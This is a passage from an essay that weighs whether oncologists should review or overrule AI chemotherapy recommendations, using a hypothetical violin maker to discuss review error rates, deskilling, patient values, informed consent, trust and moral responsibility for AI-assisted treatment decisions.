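A clinician's review may become less useful over time. Medical Economics reports that endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies have already shown deskilling, the loss of a skill through leaving it to a machine. Suppose an AI errs in 100 of 1,000 cases, and an oncologist who reviews them all adds 45 errors of her own. If she corrects half of the AI's errors, her review reduces the total by five. If her skill declines and she corrects only 40%, her review increases the total by five, even though the software and the hospital's rules haven't changed.

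*From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* argues instead that AI will make physicians more capable. It cites evidence that endoscopists find more polyps with AI and that mammogram readers make fewer mistakes with it. It also cites a review in which human-AI teams outperformed either humans or AI alone, contrary to the average results in both of Vaccaro and colleagues' analyses.

Endoscopists could find more polyps with AI and still become worse at finding them without it than they were before they started using it. That decline matters for oversight because a reviewer needs her own skill when the AI fails.

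Findings from colonoscopy may not apply well to oncology. Spotting a polyp is a visual skill that endoscopists practise all day, whereas choosing chemotherapy depends more on knowledge and reasoning. An oncologist might learn from reading the AI's reasons for its prescriptions, but probably not from just signing the orders. Younger oncologists may be at more risk, since they could start using AI before they have learned to choose treatments without it.

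### Adjusting the dose of radiotherapy

Few studies examine how clinicians use AI to choose cancer treatment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most were about diagnosis and that researchers usually measured short-term task performance instead of patients' outcomes.

Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, studied the treatment decision of whether to change the radiotherapy dose partway through a course. Doctors can raise or lower the dose for the remaining sessions according to how the tumour is responding. A higher dose is more likely to control the tumour, but also more likely to injure healthy tissue. The researchers gave doctors the records of eight past patients with lung cancer and nine with liver cancer, and asked what dose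 they would give. They then showed the doctors a recommendation from an AI system called ARCliDS, with graphs of the expected benefits and complications, and asked again.

The doctors changed 57% of their decisions for lung cancer and 47% for liver cancer. They tended to change the dose more when their original dose was further from the AI's recommendation. Two of the nine doctors who assessed the lung patients never changed a dose. One of them wrote that several major trials had shown no benefit from raising the dose, so it was "hard to have any confidence in these recommendations". A doctor who rejects advice because trial evidence contradicts it is doing what a reviewer should do, even if this may look like algorithm aversion.

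AI also made the doctors' decisions more alike. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between individual doctors rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver cancer. The low agreement without AI is arguably more striking, because it means a patient's dose depended heavily on which doctor chose it. The increase in agreement was an improvement only if the AI's advice was good, since bad advice would have led more doctors to make the same mistake.

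The study by Niraula and colleagues measures how much AI influences doctors' dose decisions, but it can't show whether those decisions get better or worse, because nobody knows how another dose would have worked. The researchers instead estimated the chance of controlling the tumour without complications before and after each change in dose. It rose by an average of only 0.1 percentage points for lung cancer and 0.6 for liver cancer. Even those gains are doubtful, because the estimates came from ARCliDS, the AI itself, so a dose could score well just by being close to the one it favoured.

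Doctors may also behave differently when a patient's health is at stake. Niraula and colleagues report that, in a 2021 study by McIntosh and colleagues, physicians choosing prostate radiotherapy were more conservative with real patients than in a simulation. That caution could raise d by leading doctors to refuse a dangerous plan, or raise f by leading them to refuse an unfamiliar plan that is better than the usual one. In Niraula and colleagues' own study, doctors tended to be more confident the closer their dose was to the standard one, and responsibility for a real patient might strengthen that preference for the standard dose.

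The tumour board in Mainz, which was treating real patients, changed only one of its 17 decisions after seeing the AI's advice, a far lower rate than in the radiotherapy study. The board may have been more cautious, but the weakness of the Mainz models could explain the difference equally well.

### How the answer changes as models improve

The same reviewer can reduce the number of harmful recommendations from one model and increase it for another. In the Turkish study of colorectal cancer, senior board members judged at least 12% of MedGemma's recommendations harmful, but only 2.3% of Gemini's. Consider a reviewer who corrects half of the harmful recommendations (d = 50%) and spoils 5% of the sound ones (f = 5%). If every recommendation she spoiled became harmful, she would correct 60 of MedGemma's harmful recommendations per 1,000 cases and add 44. With Gemini, she would correct about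 12 and add 49. A real reviewer might do better, because most of the recommendations she spoiled would probably become second-best rather than harmful.

The effect of review also depends on the reviewer's expertise. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* describes a meta-analysis of 83 studies, mostly of models that are now old, in which AI diagnosed about as accurately as non-specialist physicians but was 15.8 percentage points less accurate than specialists. Specialists could probably have improved that AI's answers in cases where generalists could not. As models improve, fewer specialists will be that much more accurate than the AI, so a hospital's earlier evidence that review improves decisions may no longer apply.

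Whenever the model changes, however, d and f need to be measured again before its new error rate goes into the formula. A better model makes fewer obvious errors, so those that remain may be harder to catch. People also check less when they expect the AI to be right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Greater trust could reduce f as well.

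For cancer treatment, even the AI's error rate, e, is uncertain. Bakir and colleagues describe a comparison of ChatGPT 5.0 with a hospital team's decisions for 599 patients with gynaecological cancers. The two disagreed about chemotherapy in 8.2% of cases. If the team was always right, ChatGPT's error rate for chemotherapy decisions was 8.2%. If the team was wrong in half of the disagreements, the rate was about 4%, plus an unknown number of cases in which both were wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors (d = 50%) and wrongly changes 5% of its correct decisions (f = 5%) improves the decisions only if the AI's error rate is above about 9%, so this evidence is not enough to tell whether she would help.

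Whether an oncologist's review improves an AI system's decisions depends on the task, the model and the reviewer. The AMA's requirement that physicians stay "in the loop" therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions, but the average losses in the meta-analyses don't show that an oncologist would make chemotherapy choices worse. A hospital can find out whether review helps only by checking what happens when its own oncologists overrule its system.

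Even that check would not settle much in the violin maker's case. If his oncologist changes the AI's order from the combination to capecitabine alone, the trials give no basis for calling her change either a correction or an error, so the hospital could not count it towards d or f.

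## What does a human doctor add besides choosing the treatment?

Even if an AI system could predict better than any oncologist how the violin maker would fare on each regimen, there would still be two arguments for keeping a doctor. The best treatment depends on what the violin maker values, and he may need to trust the person who treats him.

### What are his fingers worth?

Suppose, with invented figures, that adding oxaliplatin to capecitabine raises his chance of staying free of cancer by 3 percentage points and brings a 15% risk of lasting nerve damage. Among 100 patients like him, the drug would prevent three recurrences and leave 15 people with damaged nerves. Let w be how bad nerve damage is compared with a recurrence, so that at w = 0.1, ten cases of nerve damage are as bad as one recurrence. The drug is worth taking if:

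gain in the chance of staying cancer-free > risk of nerve damage × w

A retired teacher might consider nerve damage one tenth as bad as a recurrence. For her, the harm is 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 points and the gain is 3, so she should take the drug. The violin maker might consider it four tenths as bad, because he would lose his trade. For him, the harm is 15 × 0.4 = 6 points, so he should refuse. The harm equals the gain when nerve damage is 3 ÷ 15, or one fifth, as bad as a recurrence.

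The two patients have the same tumour and the same predicted results, yet they should choose differently. An AI system that recommended oxaliplatin to both would give one of them the wrong advice, even if its predictions were perfect.

Better predictions would still help. If they showed that the violin maker's own gain was 8 points, the break-even would rise to just over one half, and he should take the drug despite his trade. With a gain of 15 points, only someone who dreaded numb fingers more than cancer would refuse. Values therefore matter most when the gain is small compared with the harm, though some choices, such as avoiding a lethal dose of capecitabine, don't depend on the patient's values at all.

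Finding w is harder than using it. In a method health economists call the standard gamble, the violin maker would choose between certain, lasting numbness and some chance of a recurrence. If he prefers numbness to a 50% chance of recurrence, but prefers a 10% chance to numbness, his w is between 0.1 and 0.5. More questions can narrow the range.

However, he has experienced neither outcome, so he is guessing about both. Lasting nerve damage could leave him with some tingling in his fingertips, or unable to feel whether a piece of spruce is thin enough. A recurrence could be a single spot that surgeons can remove, or it could kill him. His answer may also depend on whether he hears that 15 patients in 100 get nerve damage or that 85 escape it. He may not have a settled w until somebody helps him think it through.

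### Whose values does a ranking use?

McDougall argued in *Computer knows best?* (2019) that AI treatment recommendations can undermine shared decision-making if they contain fixed, hidden value judgements. Her example was Watson for Oncology. The review *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) describes Watson as ranking treatments by how much they lengthened life, without considering quality of life. It calls the general problem "machine paternalism" because the system puts its programmers' values in place of the patient's.

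Ranking treatments by survival alone gives no weight to side effects. Oxaliplatin then ranks first if it saves any lives at all, however many patients lose feeling in their hands. A violin maker who needs that feeling for his work can't object to the ranking unless he knows it ignores side effects.

The weighting can be even harder to find in a system that learns from past prescriptions. GatorOnco's developers rewarded the system for matching the drugs their hospital's oncologists had chosen, so it would tend to reproduce whatever trade-offs those oncologists usually made, with no explicit value of w to look up.

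Human advice contains values too. NICE recommends offering the combination first, while Eslinger and Sonbol would give most older patients the single drug, and they may disagree partly about how much side effects matter. Watson only gave doctors a ranked list, and they could choose a treatment lower on it. An oncologist who knew the list was ranked by survival could explain that to the violin maker and ask what he does with his hands.

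McDougall wanted "value-flexible" systems that adjust to each patient's goals. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that these are unnecessary as long as doctors understand what the AI is aiming for and discuss it with the patient. This argument works when the AI assists a doctor. If the AI's choice takes effect without a clinician's judgement, nobody is there to relate its ranking of treatments to the patient's goals, so the system itself would have to be value-flexible.

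McDougall also saw an opportunity for a system to show patients what their choices depend on. It could let the violin maker move a slider for w and watch the recommendation change as w passes one fifth. He might find this clearer than a rushed consultation.

### What does he need to know before he consents?

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* summarises Bjerring and Busch's argument that opaque AI threatens informed consent. Deep-learning systems make so many small calculations that nobody can follow how they reach a result. If an oncologist doesn't understand why one recommends oxaliplatin, she can't explain the recommendation to her patient, and he can't make an informed decision.

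The review replies that patients need a justification more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin long before they knew how it worked. A treatment is justified if there is good evidence that it helps patients achieve something they value, and an AI system could have that kind of evidence behind it.

Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, accept the comparison with aspirin for health outcomes. But they point out that patients also want to make their own choices, and that opacity makes it hard to identify the value judgements behind a recommendation. This is the stronger version of the objection. The violin maker can consent without knowing how a network computes its recommendation, but he does need to know that the recommendation didn't take his hands into account.

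The patient also needs to know the size of the benefit, the risk of nerve damage, and that capecitabine alone is a reasonable alternative. This information is easy to give him when it comes from a trial, because he or his doctor can ask how many people his age took part. A prediction made for him alone, such as a gain of 3 percentage points, is harder to check because one patient's outcome can't show whether it was right. The best available evidence is whether the system's predictions came true for other patients. That would probably be enough for informed consent if somebody had collected it.

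Bjerring and Busch give hospitals a good reason to demand tested predictions and openly stated aims. Their argument is a weaker reason to keep AI out of treatment decisions altogether, because doctors can't fully explain their own intuitions either.

### Can an AI system find out what he values?

Supporters of AI answer the argument from values by saying that the system can ask patients what matters to them. It could take the violin maker through the standard gamble, describe numbness in several ways, give him a night to think and ask again the next day, while a hurried oncologist might do none of this.

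*Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes three ways a doctor can help a patient choose. In the informative model, the doctor supplies the facts and the patient supplies the values. In the interpretative model, the doctor helps the patient work out what those values are. In the deliberative model, the doctor and patient reason about the values together.

AI seems well suited to giving information and may also help with interpretation. Wachter doubts that AI can replace what physicians do, but he said in a KevinMD interview, *Gradually then suddenly* (2026), that it is the first technology he has seen that "essentially feels like you are talking with a human". *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (Hilbers, Nekain and colleagues, 2025), a review of 19 studies, describes one in which patients rated a chatbot's answers slightly above specialists' for empathy, clarity and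 content, though it had only 17 patients, all with pancreatic cancer. In another study, of 166 people with breast or bowel cancer, fewer than half were satisfied with the care they received from AI.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler can also cite AMIE's thorough interviews, but asking about symptoms is easier than finding out what a patient would give up to avoid a relapse.

None of this evidence shows whether patients who talk to an AI system end up with treatment that suits them. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning patients who face a choice like the violin maker's to discuss it with an AI system, an oncologist or both. They could then compare the patients' choices with their stated values, and ask them a year later whether they regretted their choices.

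AI could also predict a patient's values instead of asking about them. *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) discusses a hypothetical program, the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, which would use generative AI to help when someone else has to decide for a patient. If the violin maker were unconscious, such a program might guess what he wanted better than his family could, but he is awake and can answer. Even a correct prediction that he would refuse oxaliplatin would not count as his refusal, and a hospital with a prediction on file might be tempted to skip the conversation with him.

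Sparrow and Hatherley are most sceptical about AI's role in deliberation. They argue that machines have little to offer on questions such as whether to seek a longer life at the risk of losing one's dignity, because a machine can't "stand behind" its claims as people must before we take their moral advice seriously. An oncologist who tells the violin maker that she would keep her hands and accept the risk is giving a view she must answer for, and he can ask whether she would tell her own father the same. A language model can produce the same sentence, but it has no body or family that such a choice could affect.

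This difference is real, but it may matter to fewer patients than Sparrow and Hatherley suppose. Some people want help seeing their options clearly and would rather not hear what the doctor would do. An oncologist's opinion can also push a patient towards the oncologist's own values, which is the problem McDougall found in Watson. If the violin maker wants advice from someone who can stand behind it, the best person to ask might be another craftsman who has taken oxaliplatin.

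### Relying on a machine and trusting a person

The other argument for keeping a doctor is about trust. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that AI can be reliable and patients can rely on it, but they can't trust it because it can't be trustworthy. He fears that relationships in clinical practice may suffer from a lack of trust if patients have to rely on AI for medical decisions.

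The distinction depends on what trust involves, which *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes as counting on someone's good intentions as well as their skill, and being ready to feel betrayed. Suppose the violin maker tells his oncologist about his work, and she doesn't mention nerve damage because the clinic is running late. He could reasonably feel betrayed, since she knew the drug might affect his ability to work. If an AI system left out the same warning, he could be furious with the hospital or the developer, but it would make little sense to feel betrayed by the software. On this view, people who say they trust an AI system really trust those who built it or use it.

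Sparrow and Hatherley give some practical reasons why trust matters, even if the violin maker could rely on a good enough system without trusting it, as he relies on a lift. Patients who trust their doctor find it easier to reveal private information and to depend on her when they are ill. Researchers have also linked trust to better self-reported health, though this may be because healthier people find it easier to trust their doctors.

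The violin maker's oncologist can limit the nerve damage by stopping oxaliplatin early, but only if he tells her about the tingling. He might keep quiet for fear of losing a drug that could save his life. If he trusts her to weigh both dangers with him, he may be more willing to speak up. But he might find it easier to tell a chatbot that asks every evening and can't be disappointed in him. Only a study of actual patients could show which works better.

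Hatherley's argument leaves open whether AI may choose the treatment, but it does show that a patient who relies on AI still has to trust the people who tested the system and monitor it. He has probably never met them, whereas he can talk to his oncologist face to face. Whether one of them must also answer to him for the decision is a separate question, because a person can owe him an explanation without caring what happens to him.

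Kao (2025), in *What Makes a Good Physician?*, says patients want comfort, compassion and empathy from physicians as well as skill and judgement. Sparrow and Hatherley conclude that because "Machines can't care", people will have fewer chances to give and receive care as machines take over more of medicine.

Hilbers and colleagues mention one patient who had less distress and anxiety after using AI tools for emotional support following a cancer diagnosis. A single case proves little, but a frightened person who feels calmer at three in the morning is better off, even if the software isn't worried about him. However, the software can't give him the knowledge that he matters to someone. It can store the fact that he makes violins and bring it up at every visit, but it won't be glad that he is still making them.

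Sparrow and Hatherley concede that patients, if forced to choose, might reasonably prefer cold machines that would cure them to warm human medicine with uncertain results. They don't expect patients to face this choice, because they think medicine that involves care is likely to work better. They think this partly because people may not follow advice from a computer. The evidence they cite for this is mixed and comes from health apps and activity trackers that predate today's chatbots, so it's a weak basis for predicting how patients will respond to AI now.

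Keeping a doctor in charge doesn't guarantee care either. The cardiologist Eric Topol hoped that AI would relieve doctors of paperwork and give them more time with patients. Sparrow and Hatherley doubt this, both in that paper and in *High hopes for "Deep Medicine"?* (2025). A hospital has a reason to use the saved time to treat more patients instead, because the number of patients treated is much easier to measure than care. The violin maker's oncologist could keep full authority over his prescription and still have only eight minutes for him.

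### The doorman and the oncology nurse

Wachter compares doctors with doormen, using an idea from Rory Sutherland's 2019 book *Alchemy*. As *Cognitive capacity in the age of AI* retells it, a consultant watches the doorman of a luxury hotel, decides that his job is to open the door, and recommends an automatic one. The hotel saves his wages but loses his other work, such as greeting returning guests and noticing strangers who slip in. Wachter thinks Emanuel and his co-authors make a similar mistake by giving too little weight to what physicians do beyond diagnosing and selecting treatment, and to the chance that patients will go on valuing it.

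Emanuel and Baker-Butler call the doorman analogy "wonderful but not applicable". They mainly reply that keeping a doorman "doesn't cause deaths", whereas keeping physicians involved does if they make the AI's decisions worse. They ask whether a physician's other contributions would outweigh the loss of accuracy.

Doctors can do their other work without choosing the treatment, just as a hotel can install an automatic door and keep its doorman. If accuracy falls because oncologists overrule the AI, a hospital could take away their power to overrule it and still employ them to examine, listen to and comfort patients. The doorman comparison is a good argument for keeping a person with the patient, but it doesn't show that this person has to choose the drugs.

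Prasad goes further and asks why the person has to be an oncologist. Prasad guesses that perhaps 5% of an oncologist's week goes on long conversations about the end of life, many of which a palliative care doctor, a nurse or even a medical student could have. The *JAMA* authors might prefer AI and a local oncology nurse, picked for her bedside manner, who visits patients at home. Many patients might prefer that too, especially if the alternative is a long wait for a short appointment.

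Nurses and allied health professionals already provide much of the care that patients receive through touch, gesture and gaze, and Sparrow and Hatherley observe that their share is growing. They expect AI to take over doctors' work long before nurses' work, because software handles data more easily than it handles bodies. If they are right, Prasad's proposal would preserve much of the human contact that cancer patients have now.

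But the violin maker may want to talk to his nurse about the decision itself. Suppose the AI system has ordered oxaliplatin, and he tells her that he can't risk his hands. If she can only pass on the system's reasons and comfort him, she has no say in the decision, though he can still refuse the drug. If she can judge that the order doesn't suit him and have it changed, she is exercising clinical judgement on his case. The hospital has then replaced the oncologist with another clinician, the nurse, who would need enough training for the role.

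The 5% figure also covers only one kind of conversation. An oncologist may learn about a patient's job, his fears and the symptoms he has played down during a routine check of his blood counts. If a hospital had a nurse talk to patients and an AI system choose their treatment, it would have to make sure that what the nurse heard reached the system. That may be possible, but Prasad's proposal does not explain how.

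### What do patients with cancer say they want?

Hilbers and colleagues reviewed studies published up to February 2025, covering 2,114 patients in 15 countries. In the nine studies that asked patients to compare physicians who use AI, physicians alone and AI alone, most preferred physicians who use AI. For example, 166 of 199 patients in a melanoma study preferred AI-assisted screening. Some patients were willing to trust AI by itself, particularly when it diagnosed more accurately.

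Patients worried that AI would mean shorter appointments, fewer chances to ask questions and a less personal relationship with their doctor. Several studies found that patients who trusted AI did so largely because their physician endorsed it. A physician who endorsed an AI recommendation without looking at it would therefore mislead these patients.

The UK survey by Colliver and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Only 3% of the 475 respondents completely trusted AI to make accurate and unbiased decisions about health care, and 16% didn't trust it at all. When asked what would make AI more acceptable, 84% chose an assurance that healthcare professionals would stay involved, the most common answer, and 61% chose a clear explanation of how the AI works.

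"Involved" could describe even a visiting nurse, but the respondents' comments are more specific. Among those who described a concern, about a third asked, without prompting, for a human professional to stay in control, and about a sixth feared losing the human touch. An AI system with a kind nurse might satisfy those who feared losing the human touch, but it wouldn't satisfy those who wanted a human in control unless the nurse could also change the treatment.

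One reason to be careful with these answers is that people's views may shift as they learn more about AI. In the UK survey, 32% of respondents who said they had no understanding of AI were comfortable with AI-assisted diagnosis, compared with 93% of those who reported a good understanding. Learning about AI may make people more comfortable with it, or people who already like AI may read more about it. Hilbers and colleagues also found more acceptance in Asia than in Europe and North America.

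The answers also don't show how much accuracy patients would give up to have an oncologist make the final decision. A survey could ask them to choose between an AI system that picks the worse treatment for 5 patients in 100 and the same system with an oncologist who has the final say, where the worse treatment is picked for 7 in 100. Some of the 84% would probably still want the oncologist and others would change their minds, but a general question about what makes AI acceptable can't show how many.

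It matters why a patient wants an oncologist in control. If he expects her to catch the AI's mistakes, he may be wrong about that oncologist and that system, and he would presumably want to know. But he may instead want to make the decision with another human being, and accuracy figures wouldn't be a reason to call that preference mistaken. He may be willing to accept a slightly higher chance of getting the worse treatment, and he is entitled to take that risk.

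Stated preferences therefore deserve the most weight when a patient is choosing his own care and knows what he would give up. Surveys are a reasonable guide to what a hospital should do for patients who haven't expressed a wish, but they are a poor substitute for asking a patient who can speak for himself.

The studies that Hilbers and colleagues reviewed may be an even poorer guide to the wishes of people with advanced cancer, because less than 5% of the patients in them had cancer that had spread to distant organs. Such patients may fear that a model that predicts a poor outlook will recommend gentler treatment than they want. They often have to weigh a few more months of life against the side effects of treatment, and researchers have rarely asked them who should help them decide.

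## Must a human be responsible for the decision?

Suppose the violin maker takes oxaliplatin and loses the feeling in his fingers. He will probably want somebody to explain why he got that drug, and a nurse who comforted him but had no say in the choice can't do that. Many people would keep a clinician in charge for this reason alone. Their argument runs:

1. A decision that can kill or maim a patient needs someone who is answerable for it.
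2. An AI system can't be answerable.
3. Only a clinician who judges the individual case can be.

So a clinician must decide.

This argument could hold even if AI became more accurate than every oncologist, because it doesn't assume that clinicians choose better than AI does. But people use "responsible" in several senses, and the argument relies on only one of them.

### Causing harm, answering for it and deserving blame

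An oncologist who orders oxaliplatin helps cause the nerve damage, because it would not have happened without her order. So do the pharmacist who prepares the drug and the company that built the AI system. But people can cause harm without being responsible for it in any other sense. Hirmiz (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, gives the example of Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who drove to his in-laws' house in 1987, killed his mother-in-law and injured his father-in-law. A court acquitted him because he had been sleepwalking.

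Even before anything goes wrong, the oncologist also has a duty to protect her patient from avoidable harm. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, call this prospective responsibility, as opposed to retrospective responsibility for what somebody has already done.

A person is answerable for a decision if others can ask them for the reasons behind it and are owed a reply. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans*, adopts the philosopher Maximilian Kiener's account, on which people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to prevent it, even if they did nothing wrong. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own still owes the family an explanation and an apology. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it owes neither, according to Kiener, because nobody has a duty to guard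 against breaking vases behind doors.

To be blamed, a person must be at fault as well as answerable. If the oncologist told the violin maker about the risk of nerve damage, listened to what he said about his work and prescribed the drug with his agreement, she is answerable for the damage but not to blame. She would also be to blame if she had never mentioned the risk.

Liability, the legal duty to compensate, is another separate concept. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that liability and moral accountability can each exist without the other. For example, an insurer could pay the violin maker for his lost work without anyone explaining anything to him.

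The argument for keeping a clinician in charge is that someone should be answerable for the decision. This doesn't mean that there must always be someone to blame, and a compensation fund would not be enough.

### Does every dangerous decision need someone to answer for it?

Nobody is responsible for the violin maker's cancer, but he accepts the risk of treatment on other people's advice. If they can't give him a reason for that advice, he can't tell whether they considered his interests. Knowing the reason also lets him disagree with it before treatment starts.

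Holding doctors answerable may also protect other patients, because a doctor who expects to explain a prescription has a reason to think about it first. Habli and colleagues argue that accountability helps prevent complacency among professionals and supports patients' trust in them.

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, discuss an objection based on quality control. A customer may accept that 2.5% of a factory's products are defective. By the same reasoning, if an AI system diagnoses cancer correctly 97.5% of the time and the profession regards that as good enough, perhaps nobody has done wrong when it makes an error, and the error needs no explanation.

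This objection can show that nobody is to blame for a particular error, but not that nobody has to answer for it. Somebody decided that 97.5% was good enough, and a patient among the other 2.5% can reasonably ask why. The first premise therefore seems right. However, that person might be answering for the policy of using the system, and might never have heard of this patient.

### What does an AI system that gives reasons still lack?

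A language model will give reasons for its recommendation whenever a patient asks, which may seem to cast doubt on the second premise. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) argues that giving reasons doesn't make the model responsible. The paper relies on Edmund Pellegrino, an American physician and philosopher of medicine, who held that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. Pellegrino thought doctors take on a special responsibility through an "act of profession", a public promise to use their knowledge for the good of the sick.

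For Pellegrino, clinical judgement has to settle what can be wrong with the patient, what can be done and what should be done for this person. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that AI can help with the first two. They think the last requires a moral agent, who has three responsibilities that AI can't bear:

- Epistemic responsibility is the duty to justify applying general knowledge to one patient. A prediction that oxaliplatin will probably help doesn't yet justify giving it to a violin maker.
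- Relational responsibility is the duty to respond to the patient as a suffering person. Software can process signs of suffering without feeling called upon to help.
- Phronetic responsibility, from the Greek word for practical wisdom, is the duty to act rightly in a particular case, which may mean setting aside the usual protocol.

Some of this argument is open to doubt. A well-designed system might ask the violin maker about his work and advise against oxaliplatin because of it, as a wise doctor might. Omeljančiuk and colleagues would reply that a language model only mimics rational thought and that more data could not change this. But they also mention philosophers who hold that lacking inner properties such as free will should not exclude AI from moral agency. The second premise would be hard to defend if it depended on proving that no machine could ever be conscious.

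Suppose an AI system tells a violin maker with cancer that it recommended oxaliplatin because a relapse seemed worse than numb fingers. His oncologist could give the same reason, but she would be giving it as part of keeping her promise to look after him, and others can hold her to that promise. He can tell her it is a bad reason, and her colleagues can make her defend it. The AI system has made no such promise, and if its explanation is false or careless, he can only complain to the people who built it or chose to use it.

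Hirmiz makes a related point about blame, following the philosophers John Danaher and Robert Sparrow. Danaher holds that only something with beliefs and desires can deserve blame, and Sparrow holds that punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer. Answerability requires less than this, but it does require someone with a duty to answer, and no existing AI system has a duty to anyone. Bleher and Braun (2022) report in *Diffused responsibility* that European lawyers have debated treating AI systems as legal persons. Doing so might create a fund to compensate victims, but they would still have nobody to question about the decision.

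### Could the hospital or the developer answer instead?

A pacemaker decides thousands of times a day whether to stimulate a patient's heart. No cardiologist approves each pulse, even though a wrong decision can kill the patient. If the device is defective, its maker is held responsible, and few people would feel safer if a clinician had to judge each beat. So the third premise can't be true of every dangerous decision.

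An AI system that recommends cancer treatment differs from a pacemaker in two ways. First, Habli and colleagues observe that developers have kept the software in devices such as pacemakers tightly defined so that it behaves predictably. The maker can therefore say what the device should have done and often what went wrong, whereas the developer of a complex AI system may be unable to explain why it recommended oxaliplatin. Second, a cardiologist decides that the patient needs a pacemaker and is responsible for that decision, while the maker is responsible for how the device works. An AI system that chooses chemotherapy also makes the treatment decision, as the cardiologist does with a pacemaker.

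Smith and colleagues nevertheless think that developers should answer for their systems' advice. They quote an IBM consultant who said that Watson for Oncology made recommendations, not decisions. A company that describes its product this way can leave the clinician to take the blame for the product's errors. Smith and colleagues call the clinician a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

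On their account, someone is responsible for a consequence if they acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it. A company that sells an AI system to hospitals does so voluntarily. It can foresee that some recommendations will be wrong, though not which ones, and that clinicians will follow some of those.

Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma so intensively that they died less often than other patients, and the model learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk. No hospital used the model, but if one had, a busy doctor might have sent home an asthmatic patient who then died. Smith and colleagues would hold both the doctor and the developer responsible, which seems right, because either could have noticed that the prediction made no medical sense.

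Hirmiz disagrees about AI that decides by itself. She argues that if the company has disclosed the system's limits, holding the company responsible for an unpredictable decision would be like holding parents responsible for their grown-up children, a comparison she takes from Sparrow. But parents can stop answering for their children because the children can now answer for themselves, which an AI system can't do. Bleher and Braun describe a better comparison, by the philosopher Daniel Tigard, to pet owners, who answer for the damage their pets do even when they could neither foresee it nor directly control the animal. A developer has more control than a pet owner, since it chooses what the system may do and can withdraw the system from sale.

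Hirmiz also considers whether the patient could be responsible because he consented. She objects that a sick person who must accept AI care or go untreated has no real choice. Her objection is convincing when AI is the only care available. It is less convincing when a patient turns down an oncologist because he prefers the AI system, though even he hasn't agreed to go without an explanation.

So a hospital and a developer can both be answerable, but they may have trouble justifying a decision to the patient it affected. If the violin maker asks why he got oxaliplatin, the hospital might reply that in its tests the AI system chose treatments better than its oncologists did. That is a good reason for using the system on patients in general, but he could object that nobody asked what he did for a living. The hospital could apologise and have the developer add the question, but only after the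 drug had numbed his fingers.

An oncologist who had judged the patient's case could have explained before the first infusion why she thought the benefit was worth the risk to him, and he could then have told her that she had his priorities wrong. The third premise is therefore false as stated, but it is partly right. Others can answer for using the system, but someone has to know the patient's case to explain why a treatment suits him. An oncologist who signed his order along with twenty-nine other orders can't explain this any better than the hospital's director can.

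### What control and knowledge does responsibility require?

Even an oncologist who studies the case may not be able to answer for everything that led to the decision. Habli and colleagues set out two conditions for moral responsibility that go back to Aristotle. A person must have enough control over the action, and know enough about what she is doing and its likely consequences. She is not excused if she lost control through recklessness or was ignorant through negligence.

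Their example is the AI Clinician, a system from Imperial College London for treating sepsis. When they wrote about it in 2020, its developers had tested it only on old records.

Every four hours, the system used 48 measurements from the patient's record to recommend doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. A doctor made the final decision about whether to follow the advice, but she couldn't change how the system reached it or see why it recommended those doses.

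The system also lacked some of her knowledge. Patients lose fluid in ways that no electronic record captures, so it might recommend more fluid for someone who a doctor could see already had too much. It might also treat a wildly abnormal blood result as real when a doctor might dismiss it as a laboratory error.

Habli and colleagues think this leaves the doctor with two bad options. She can work out the treatment herself, in which case the system adds little, or she can accept its advice blindly, which further weakens her control and knowledge. Smith and colleagues add that she can be at fault for following bad advice or rejecting good advice, and that she can't tell whether the advice is good or bad.

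The dilemma is real, but it is less severe for the violin maker's oncologist. Although she can't check how the system predicted his benefit from oxaliplatin, she can check that it had the right cancer stage and test results, find out how accurate its predictions have been, and ask him about his hands. This gives her enough control and knowledge to be responsible for relying on the prediction, though not for the prediction itself.

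Cancer doctors have always relied on other people's work, but Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that each member of an ordinary team can, in principle, account for their contribution. An oncologist who doubts a pathology report can ask the pathologist to look at the slide again and explain what he sees. With an opaque AI system, the most important step may be one that nobody can reconstruct.

### The responsibility gap

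Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", where someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. As Lang and colleagues summarise the argument, people are responsible only for what they can adequately predict and control, and they can't adequately predict or control a machine that changes its own behaviour as it learns. So nobody is responsible for some of what the machine does.

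Hirmiz retells one of Matthias's examples, in which a robot learns to gallop because this saves its battery, then runs into a child. Giubilini describes another of Matthias's examples, a program for detecting lung cancer that misses few tumours but raises many false alarms. Some healthy people then go through fear, expense and needless treatment, and apparently no one is responsible.

Matthias wrote about machines that rewrite their rules while in use. A hospital can avoid that problem by using a model that changes only when the developer updates it. But such a model may still be opaque, and two later cases show how a responsibility gap could arise even when a doctor makes the final decision.

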